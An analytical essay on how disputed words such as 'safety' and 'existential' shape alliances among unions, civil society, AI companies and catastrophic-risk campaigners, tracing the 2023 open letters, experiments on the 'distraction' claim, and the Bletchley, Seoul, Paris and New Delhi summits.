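# How Disputed Words for AI Harm Shape Political Alliances

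## Four words and four groups that use them differently

Since 2021, legislators in the European Union and the United States have been writing laws on artificial intelligence. People lobbying for and against these laws repeatedly use the words "existential", "systemic", "safety" and "high-risk", but they don't all mean the same thing by them. A law usually needs supporters who have little else in common, so it matters whether a shared word helps them work together or helps their opponents divide them.

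"Safety" has the widest range of meanings. National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, uses it to talk about patients in hospital now. It surveyed nurses and concluded that AI often contradicts their clinical judgement and threatens patient safety. Bourgon (2023), chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research charity in Berkeley, told the US Senate in *Written statement* that MIRI studies how to make "smarter-than-human AI systems safe". Google uses the word in the name of its Trust and Safety team. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reported that the company had moved 90% of an AI ethics group into that team. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the US government's idea of AI safety included young people's mental health.

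Four groups do most of the arguing over these words. Labour means the unions. Civil society means non-profit groups that work on civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, children or democracy. The AI industry means the companies that build AI and their investors. The catastrophic-risk community means the researchers, charities and campaigners, including MIRI, whose main concern is extinction or mass-casualty harm from advanced AI.

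In December 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held a closed-door forum on "doomsday scenarios", and all four groups were on the guest list. Prominent researchers and executives had signed a short public statement on extinction risk about half a year earlier. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) listed a director from the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, among the participants. Schumer's office later published *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, which has fifteen outside contributors, none of them a union.

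Written statements from 2023 show how differently people use "existential". In its strict sense, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, while a "catastrophic risk" is a risk of mass death or very large damage short of extinction. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) opens by arguing that we should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), from Data & Society, a non-profit institute that studies the social effects of AI, grants that doomsday is a risk but sees no evidence that it deserves lawmakers' "undivided attention". *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), from a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, treats "AI Doomerism" itself as the threat. A year later, Casado (2024) used "existential" to describe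 a mood in the headline *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. Leaders of the actors' union applied the word to jobs, warning members in a letter of an "existential threat to member work" (reported in Carter 2023, *SAG-AFTRA*).

| Group | "Existential" | "Safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | The loss of members' work, in the actors' letter that Carter reported | Protection of patients from AI that undermines nurses' judgement, for National Nurses United |
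| Civil society | A hypothetical danger that should not crowd out present harms, for Haven | A question about who benefits: Haven asks "whose safety is protected" |
| AI industry | An anxiety with little evidence behind it, for Casado | The work of a company team that absorbed most of an ethics group, in Albergotti's report on Google |
| Catastrophic-risk community | Humanity's loss of control of the future, for Bourgon | Making smarter-than-human AI systems safe, for Bourgon |

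Of the four groups, only the actors give "existential" a different meaning. Haven, Casado and Bourgon all use it for roughly the same event, but they disagree about how likely that event is and how much of a legislator's time it should take. Better definitions would not settle that disagreement. The groups do mean different things by "safety", so either a nurse or a MIRI researcher could get everything they wanted without the other gaining anything.

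"High-risk" and "systemic" differ from the other words because they have technical legal definitions. In the EU's AI Act and Colorado's law, "high-risk" covers AI used in listed sensitive settings such as hiring, credit or policing. The category depends on the use, so a tool that screens job applications can be high-risk though it could never kill anyone. In EU law, "systemic risk" is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, whereas civil society groups often use "systemic" to mean harm built into institutions. Researchers split in a similar way. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the literature on AI ethics with that on AI safety. It found that ethics researchers studied the "systemic impacts" of AI already in use, chiefly through biased algorithms, while safety researchers wrote about "accumulative systemic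 risks" alongside uninterpretable models and the goals that AI systems might acquire.

None of the four groups has a single view. National Nurses United wants an immediate pause on AI in health care, and the title of Mills Rodrigo (2026), *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, suggests that this is far from the labour mainstream. Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union AFT, has moved beyond jobs, insisting that people must stay in charge of society, "not a robot, and not a chatbot", a concern close to MIRI's. In civil society, Haven warned Congress against distraction by hypothetical scenarios, while the youth-oriented group Fidutam told the same forum in its *AI Insight Forum Statement* that fixing current problems would feed into "a long-term safety agenda". Industry is divided too. Ng (2023), an investor like Casado, dismissed "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe"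 in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. OpenAI sent its head of preparedness, a post that suggests the company does not share Ng's view.

Members of the catastrophic-risk community disagree about how closely to work with other causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, wants extinction and biased lending treated as separate problems with separate names. The Future of Life Institute, which is also known for its work on existential risk, signed a letter about workers' rights in May 2026. The two positions are compatible in principle, but they lead to different allies.

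### How people agree without agreeing

A frame is a way of describing an issue that selects which problem, cause and remedy the audience sees. At the Senate forum, Casado described the problem as alarm, with people making dramatic claims based on little data and panic leading to bad regulation. The remedy for that is restraint by lawmakers. Haven described false arrests, biased medical treatment and arbitrary decisions on benefits, for which the remedy is legislation with compulsory testing and the option of not using AI at all. Neither needed to dispute the other's facts. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) notes that another frame, the "arms race", was gaining ground worldwide. This frame presents a foreign rival as the problem and makes going faster look like the remedy.

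A coalition magnet is an idea vague and attractive enough for groups with different interests to support it. Béland and Cox, who developed the concept, give sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity as examples. In their account, a coalition magnet also needs policy entrepreneurs, people who actively promote the idea and use it to recruit supporters.

Childcare policy shows how this recruiting works. *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change* (Mohun Himmelweit and Lee, 2022) compares policy documents from four countries that came late to public childcare. In Germany and South Korea, politicians presented childcare as an answer to several national problems at once, and conservatives who might have been expected to resist went along. In England, governments tied it to a scattered set of their own priorities, and in Japan mostly to the low birth rate. No comparable alliance formed in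 either country, and reform there was weaker. The enrolment figures fit this argument less well. Between 2005 and 2018, the share of under-threes in childcare rose from 17% to 38% in Germany, but it also doubled in Japan, from 16% to 32%. The contrast is clearer in spending, though with only four countries it is hard to rule out other causes. Still, it is plausible that a policy wins more support when it seems to solve more problems, because more people then have their own reason to back it.

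An incompletely theorised agreement, by contrast, is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for agreement on a measure among people who disagree about the reasons for it. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of laws that protect unions from coercion by employers. One supporter values unions because they are democratic, another because they keep industrial peace, and a third because they protect basic rights. All three can vote for the same law as long as they don't have to vote on the reasons. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) advises people who disagree about an abstraction to move to something more particular.

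That is close to the opposite of a coalition magnet, which gathers people around something abstract. Sunstein also recognised that people can agree on abstractions. Legislators have often created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "reasonable" or provide "a margin of safety", and then left others to work out what that meant. The agreement is real, but much of the dispute moves from the legislature to the agency.

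In 2021, Stix and Maas applied Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement to AI policy, when the field seemed to be splitting into people worried about present harms and people worried about more advanced systems. They thought such agreements suited cases where the disagreement would not be resolved soon and the practical problem could not wait. Rules on military AI were one candidate. Another was action against AI-generated disinformation, because a society that cannot tell what is true is badly placed to deal with either set of dangers. They acknowledged that such an agreement can break without warning when a new question comes up, because nobody has established its limits, and that it can cut short a conversation that might have led both sides to a better policy. They worried most about agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement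 and produces no policy. Their example of a sound agreement was a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

A recent case is the letter to Congress that the Future of Life Institute signed in 2026. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the AFL-CIO, civil rights organisations and Data & Society were among those asking for a federal baseline of worker protection that states could exceed. The letter mentions discrimination, privacy and surveillance at work, but not extinction. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the others had sent the letter, and the text doesn't include any reasons of its own for signing. Signing a letter takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of whether the signatories would stay allied once a bill forced them to trade one demand against another.

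If vague words work as coalition magnets, groups with different worries should gather behind a term like "AI safety", and bills written in such terms should attract unlikely combinations of supporters and win votes that narrow wording would lose. But opponents can present the least popular thing a vague word covers as its whole meaning, and wait for the allies who never cared about that thing to leave. This leads to a conflicting prediction, that opponents will attack a bill through its broad wording.

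### The quarrel over "AI safety"

By early 2024, people in the field were arguing about whether the term "AI safety" had become too broad. In Albergotti's account, for most of the previous decade only a small group concerned with catastrophic risk had used the phrase, and people who worked on biased algorithms or surveillance saw themselves as working in other fields. After ChatGPT's release, the phrase spread to cover nearly every drawback of automation, including the ethnic mix in generated pictures. One person who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee feared that conservatives would start to equate "AI safety" with "woke AI", and that work on bioweapons would suffer from being associated with content moderation.

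Yudkowsky went further. He told Albergotti that most people working on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening the vocabulary to kill off efforts to prevent extinction. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, made the milder argument that people should name the thing they are worried about, whether deepfakes or open-source models. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, blamed people "obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning diversity programmes, for a "purposeful confusion of terms".

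Nelson replied that the definition had always been broad. Academic researchers had first worked out what safe algorithmic systems required, and trust and safety teams at technology companies had built on that work. On this account, the British government changed the meaning when it set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and confined it to technical problems with future advanced systems.

Both histories are probably right about different things. As the name of a research field, "AI safety" comes from writers on extinction such as Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then from a 2016 agenda of technical problems. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* gives this history. As an ordinary word for what companies owe the people who use their products, "safety" is older and broader, and nobody had to take it from the research field. The charge of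 deliberate dilution rests on a guess about motives, and neither Yudkowsky nor Solana offered Albergotti evidence of a plan. The risk that the attendee described does not depend on a plan, because opponents can exploit a broad word no matter who broadened it.

### How far apart the researchers are

The quarrel reflects a split between two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, that seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model in turn to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these mixed the vocabulary of both fields. They then mapped co-authorship and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people from the same community.

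The 83.1% figure probably makes the field look more divided than it is. Among the 4,564 authors in the map, all with at least two papers, 27% had written purely on safety, 22% purely on ethics, and 51% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also give the in-camp share for each side, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These combine to exactly 83.1% if the calculation includes only two camps, so they presumably either left out the mixed half or sorted each mixed author into one side.

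Roytburg and Miller's data only weakly support the idea that a few people hold the safety and ethics fields together. The best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest routes between the two camps, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, so most of that concentration is typical of academic networks. There is better evidence of a real but modest gap between the camps: only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps of co-authorship, against 21.5% under random labels.

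Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers, from the two main conferences in that field, with those of 1,780 safety papers, most from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" distinguished the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" the safety ones. Yet the two sets of papers have grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. This fits the complaint that "safety" is broadening, except that here safety researchers are broadening it themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh offer another possible explanation, that AI writing tools are making all scientific prose sound the same.

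Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also name four ways people handle the divide. In "radical confrontation" each side tries to discredit the other. In "disengagement" people decline to discuss their differences, often in the name of neutrality. In "compartmentalized coexistence" the two sides share a venue but talk past each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer "critical bridging", in which people state their disagreements openly and work together on shared problems, such as opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

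Yudkowsky's remarks about the bias researchers are an example of confrontation. The Senate forum looks like coexistence, since each speaker filed a separate statement about a separate danger. The 2026 letter on workers is harder to place. Its signatories agreed on something specific, which is more than coexistence usually produces. But they could sign without discussing extinction, and critical bridging would have required that discussion.

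## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of distraction

The split between AI safety and AI ethics became a public quarrel in spring 2023, over two short texts that appeared ten weeks apart.

The earlier one, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed that month, Goudarzi (2023) reported, and the total later passed 31,000. The institute's list of prominent signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the director of MIRI, and people from civil society such as Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and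 Digital Policy.

The pause letter offered something to nearly everyone who worried about AI. One paragraph listed propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace us and "loss of control of our civilization". The proposed remedies included watermarks for synthetic media, outside audits, liability for harm and institutions to cope with economic disruption. A footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a landmark 2021 AI ethics paper on the harms of very large language models.

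Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper the letter had cited, criticised it on 31 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals and turned the discussion towards imaginary digital minds. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary of their reply on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations" and calls for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

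Mitchell went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, arguing that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". One of those supporters was the Musk Foundation, the institute's largest listed donor, which gave about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

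On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by its release, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed. OpenAI's Sam Altman had not signed the pause letter and had criticised it for lacking "technical nuance", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

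The sentence of 30 May contains no demand, unlike the pause letter, and has no more technical nuance. A pause would have delayed OpenAI's work by six months, while agreeing that extinction should be a priority committed it to nothing. "Extinction" is a precise word, but "global priority" is vague enough to work as a coalition magnet, and it brought in the heads of companies that the pause letter had been aimed at. The shorter text also dropped the letter's points about jobs, propaganda and watermarks, so unions and civil rights groups had little reason to sign. The Center's press release describes a coalition of AI experts, philosophers, ethicists, lawyers and scientists, but does not mention unions or civil rights organisations. It adds that harms people already feel must be dealt with too, but the signatories endorsed only the sentence.

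### What the critics mean by "distraction"

The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from the harms AI causes now. The claim is older than the two 2023 texts. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, reports interviews with experts who worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from "the pressing issues of the day". The 2023 texts turned this academic worry into a slogan, which people used to mean at least four different things.

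One version of the distraction charge is that public attention is limited, so headlines about the end of humanity draw it away from wrongful arrests and biased hiring tools. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

Another form of the charge is about money and talent. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that ethics researchers see the extinction camp as better organised, and better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative dangers.

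The charge of distraction is most relevant to new laws when it concerns regulators' time. Sarah Myers West, quoted on the AI Now Institute page *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, thought the focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR similarly accused corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

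The last meaning of the charge is that companies benefit from extinction talk. Bristow and colleagues collect the ways critics think this happens. Extinction talk makes a product sound powerful, which helps attract investors and recruits. It lets executives ask for regulation of a future technology while avoiding rules on copyright, surveillance or pay today. If that regulation does come, it may be burdensome enough to keep smaller competitors out.

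These four claims can be true or false independently. The public might be unmoved by extinction headlines while a senator spends more time in meetings about extinction risk, or companies might gain even if nobody is distracted.

### Was there one movement to split?

In a July 2023 essay, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, Bender also objected to the way journalists described the quarrel. A schism requires an earlier unity, and Bristow and colleagues, who cite the essay, don't include one in their account of the two communities' origins. They trace ethics research to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and safety research to problems in mid-twentieth-century control theory. Roytburg and Miller call the divide a "schism", but their data begin in 2020 and don't show that the two communities were ever united.

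If Bender is right, the extinction statement can't have broken an alliance, though it may have made one harder to build. The point also weakens part of the distraction claim, because two movements with different donors and university departments are not obviously taking each other's money. They do need the same congressional committees and newspaper pages, so it is still plausible that they compete for attention.

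The argument also did not stop everyone from working together. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, published a joint letter calling for three US policies to address both current and future harms. Bristow and colleagues found that the two sides already supported many of the same policy proposals.

### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

For two years, people argued over the distraction claim with little evidence about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) then reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance.

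Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 US participants, Study 2 (May 2024) had 1,500 from the US and 1,500 from the UK, and Study 3 (June 2024) had 4,800 from the US.

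Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 used all three measures.

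The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how ratings of immediate harms changed among people who read the extinction headlines, with P values adjusted for testing many hypotheses. A dash means that the article reports no such result.

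| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | — | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Capability, scale of 1 to 10 | — | — | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | — | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | — | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only the one from Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from zero. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, as a critic would expect. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. However, Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and each person rated all the statements, rather than one per category as in Study 2. The published figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error of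 about 0.3 points, so its results are compatible with a drop of up to 0.2 on a ten-point scale but not with one of 0.4. Extinction headlines might therefore slightly reduce how serious people think present harms are, but a large effect looks unlikely.

Across all the groups in Study 3, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The abstract's summary that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks is stronger than this finding, because someone can think a disaster improbable and still want a government to prevent it.

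Participants saw five headlines and answered once, with no follow-up weeks later, so the experiments can't measure the effect of years of coverage. They could also rate every outcome a nine, so the ratings didn't force them to choose. Hoes and Gilardi had participants in the first two studies rank the outcomes, which comes closer to testing the idea that attention is limited, but the article's main results use the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

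That seems right about public concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, also treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas. It discusses the result alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. An experiment on newspaper readers can't show whether such a gap exists among officials.

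### Money, lawmakers and companies

The most systematic attempt to assess the other parts is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025). They are mostly philosophers, and they conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so their evidence is worth examining piece by piece.

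They cite an earlier analysis that found continued funding for AI ethics organisations after the spring of 2023. The Ford Foundation, for instance, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, against $570,000 over five years in 2021. This rules out a sudden collapse in funding, but it doesn't show what such groups would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. A foundation that has always funded civil rights work is also the least likely to show a shift. Publication figures also give little sign that ethics research is being deprived of support. Roytburg and Miller classed 2,959 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 as purely about ethics and 2,874 as purely about safety. But two of their twelve conferences are devoted to ethics research, and safety had more authors, 9,634 to 7,264.

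Lawmakers did start spending time on large-scale risk. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law among the events since the institute's letter. The campaigners had an interest in taking credit, and ChatGPT would probably have led to hearings anyway. Still, it is awkward for them to say their letter set the agenda while their allies say it displaced nothing.

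As evidence that present harms did not lose out, Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as the most advanced models. They add that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that the UK's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 emphasised existential risk, but they think this is normal for an international meeting. The critics' case would be much stronger if they could name a bill on present harms that stalled because a committee was busy with extinction. Hanna and Bender's main example is the set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to Biden in summer 2023, which they call "toothless". The commitments may have been weak, but that doesn't show that stronger rules on present harms were available.

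At least one prominent believer in the distraction argument, the Princeton computer scientist and *AI Snake Oil* co-author Arvind Narayanan, wrote after Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared that the argument had been a mistake. He didn't think it was true of advocacy coalitions either, because the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work since the 2023 order, even though they were unwilling to cooperate.

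The claim about companies is the hardest to test, because an executive could sign the statement out of sincere fear or as a lobbying tactic. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the strategy would make sense, since frightening legislators is a risky way to avoid regulation. They also attribute the investment boom to ChatGPT rather than to talk of doom. That boom took funding for generative AI to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. Even if both arguments are right, companies may still have gained something from the statement.

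A better objection is that industry has used both stories. The extinction story suited some companies and the distraction story suited others, so if corporate benefit discredits one, it discredits both. Nick Clegg, then in charge of Meta's global affairs, argued that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions, which is close to the critics' position. The investor Casado, by contrast, saw fear of AI as the real threat.

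The two sides disagree about how likely extinction is, and Bristow and colleagues suspect that this is one of the roots of the quarrel and drives the disputes about resources. Hanna and Bender, who compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", consider any hour a regulator spends on extinction wasted, and so a distraction by definition. Progress since then has made the comparison hard to defend. But someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility would want regulators to spend that hour on it even if other work suffered. Measuring the trade-off can't settle whether it is worth making.

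### The critics' best reply

A critic can accept Hoes and Gilardi's findings and still object to the new vocabulary. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023), published two weeks after Biden's executive order, makes such an objection. Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, agreed that politicians were still addressing present harms. Vice President Kamala Harris had just defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity, and the executive order dealt with housing, work and education. But Chen worried that treating these harms as "safety" problems would narrow the remedies to technical audits, standards and reporting requirements. Those remedies don't address mass surveillance or the weakening of workers' bargaining power, because an AI system can pass every test while its owner uses it to drive down wages.

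Chen's precedent comes from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration promoted the protection of Black Americans from white mobs as a "right to safety" from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, that wording implied that lawful violence was acceptable, and reformers who had wanted to stop the violence ended up modernising the police.

Chen argues by analogy and offers no case of an AI law that the word "safety" had already weakened. But the argument does identify a harm that the attention experiments can't detect. Chen observes that politicians like "safe AI" because it works as a coalition magnet. This hurts groups whose demands go beyond testing and disclosure. Chen advised them to resist the label, and Data & Society's later choices are consistent with that advice. It appeared on the same letter as the Future of Life Institute in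 2026, but that letter was about workers' rights.

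## The word "safety" at AI summits and government institutes

When Chen advised campaigners to resist the "safety" label in November 2023, Britain had just hosted the first international summit to use it. Representatives of 28 countries and the EU attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), states that "AI safety" had no agreed definition. It suggests a very wide one, the prevention of physical, psychological or economic harm from AI, whether to one person or the whole world.

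The agenda was much narrower than the definition. The government focused on two dangers from the most capable models, misuse (in biological or cyber attacks, for example) and loss of human control. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to existing forums such as the OECD and to each country's domestic policy. It also limited the event to about 100 participants. Computer Weekly reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak didn't think people should lose sleep over existential risk yet, but thought the consequences would be serious enough to justify the focus.

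Two days before the summit, the TUC, Britain's union federation, released an open letter to Sunak that it had organised with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed, including the AFL-CIO, the International Trade Union Confederation, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. The signatories made a version of the distraction claim, calling the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks while algorithms were already firing workers and profiling loan applicants by postcode. Their main demand was an "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to AI. They didn't ask for any particular law, which probably made it easier for union confederations and a software foundation to sign the same text.

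The signatories kept the word "safety" but argued that making AI "truly safe" also meant dealing with these harms. The government's own definition supported their argument.

Vice President Harris made a similar argument from inside government, in a speech at the US Embassy in London on the summit's first day (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She accepted that AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks could endanger humanity and demanded global action. Then she described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs. "Is that not existential for her?" she asked. She concluded that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

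Harris used "existential" much as the actors' union had, to mean the ruin of a particular person's life. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads her question as "safety for whom?" and calls AI safety a "boundary object", a concept that different communities can share loosely without agreeing on what it means. A boundary object is similar to a coalition magnet, except that it lets people cooperate whether or not it attracts anyone new. Wang's example is Biden's wide-ranging executive order.

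Harris's question is a good argument for taking the woman's case seriously, but it doesn't help an official choose between the two kinds of danger when both need the same staff. Her own announcements kept them fairly separate. She launched a US AI Safety Institute to test models, while the promise to protect workers' rights and prevent discrimination came largely from ten philanthropies with $200 million between them.

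In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), signatories including the US and China call fairness, bias mitigation and human rights "critically important" and warn of possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier models. But their agenda for future work covers only frontier risks. Britain's new AI Safety Institute had a wider remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for its first tests: capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, the strength of safeguards, loss of control, and "societal impacts", which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

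### Three summits without "safety" in the title

South Korea hosted the next meeting in May 2024 and called it the AI Seoul Summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the hosts had dropped "safety" from the name and made innovation and inclusion core themes. Lee Jong-Ho, the Korean science minister, hoped for cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion", according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024).

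The Seoul summit did not have "safety" in its title, but it arguably did more for safety than the Bletchley summit had. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the UK government published, leaders took note of new Frontier AI Safety Commitments by companies and pledged to support a network of safety institutes. Japan, South Korea and Canada announced their own institutes.

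The substance also changed at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy, said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and that the word "action" would show people that governments were "not just meeting to meet". *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) lists the summit's five themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. On paper, this agenda was much closer to the TUC's concerns than Bletchley's had been.

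Neither side of the 2023 quarrel got much attention at the Paris summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that participants had to hastily organise presentations on emerging threats in hotels around the city, and that talk of current harms was also "notably muted". The summit focused on investment instead, with Macron announcing €109 billion for French AI.

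The Paris summit was a rough test of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Its organisers dismissed extinction as science fiction, so if the claim is right, the summit should have given more attention to present harms. According to RUSI, it did not. This is one think tank's impression of one event, but it suggests that enthusiasm for growth can displace both subjects.

The Paris summit angered campaigners on catastrophic risk. Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, complained that it had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that the organisers had pushed the International AI Safety Report, meant as AI's equivalent of the UN climate assessments, into a back room. MacCarthy (2025) welcomed the outcome in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, arguing that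 politicians had adopted the "malleable" term "AI safety" to discuss real dangers such as cyberattacks while keeping "AI doomers" happy.

The new title didn't win over the US, the most important sceptic. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, and The Journal reported that he referred derisively to Harris's 2023 speech. The US then refused to sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain also refused, complaining that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance.

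India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, brought them back. The table shows the title each host chose and who endorsed the main declaration.

| Summit | Word in the title | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | None | Ten countries and the EU at the leaders' session, including the US but not China |
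| Paris, February 2025 | Action | The US and the UK refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | 86 countries and two organisations at first, including the US and China |

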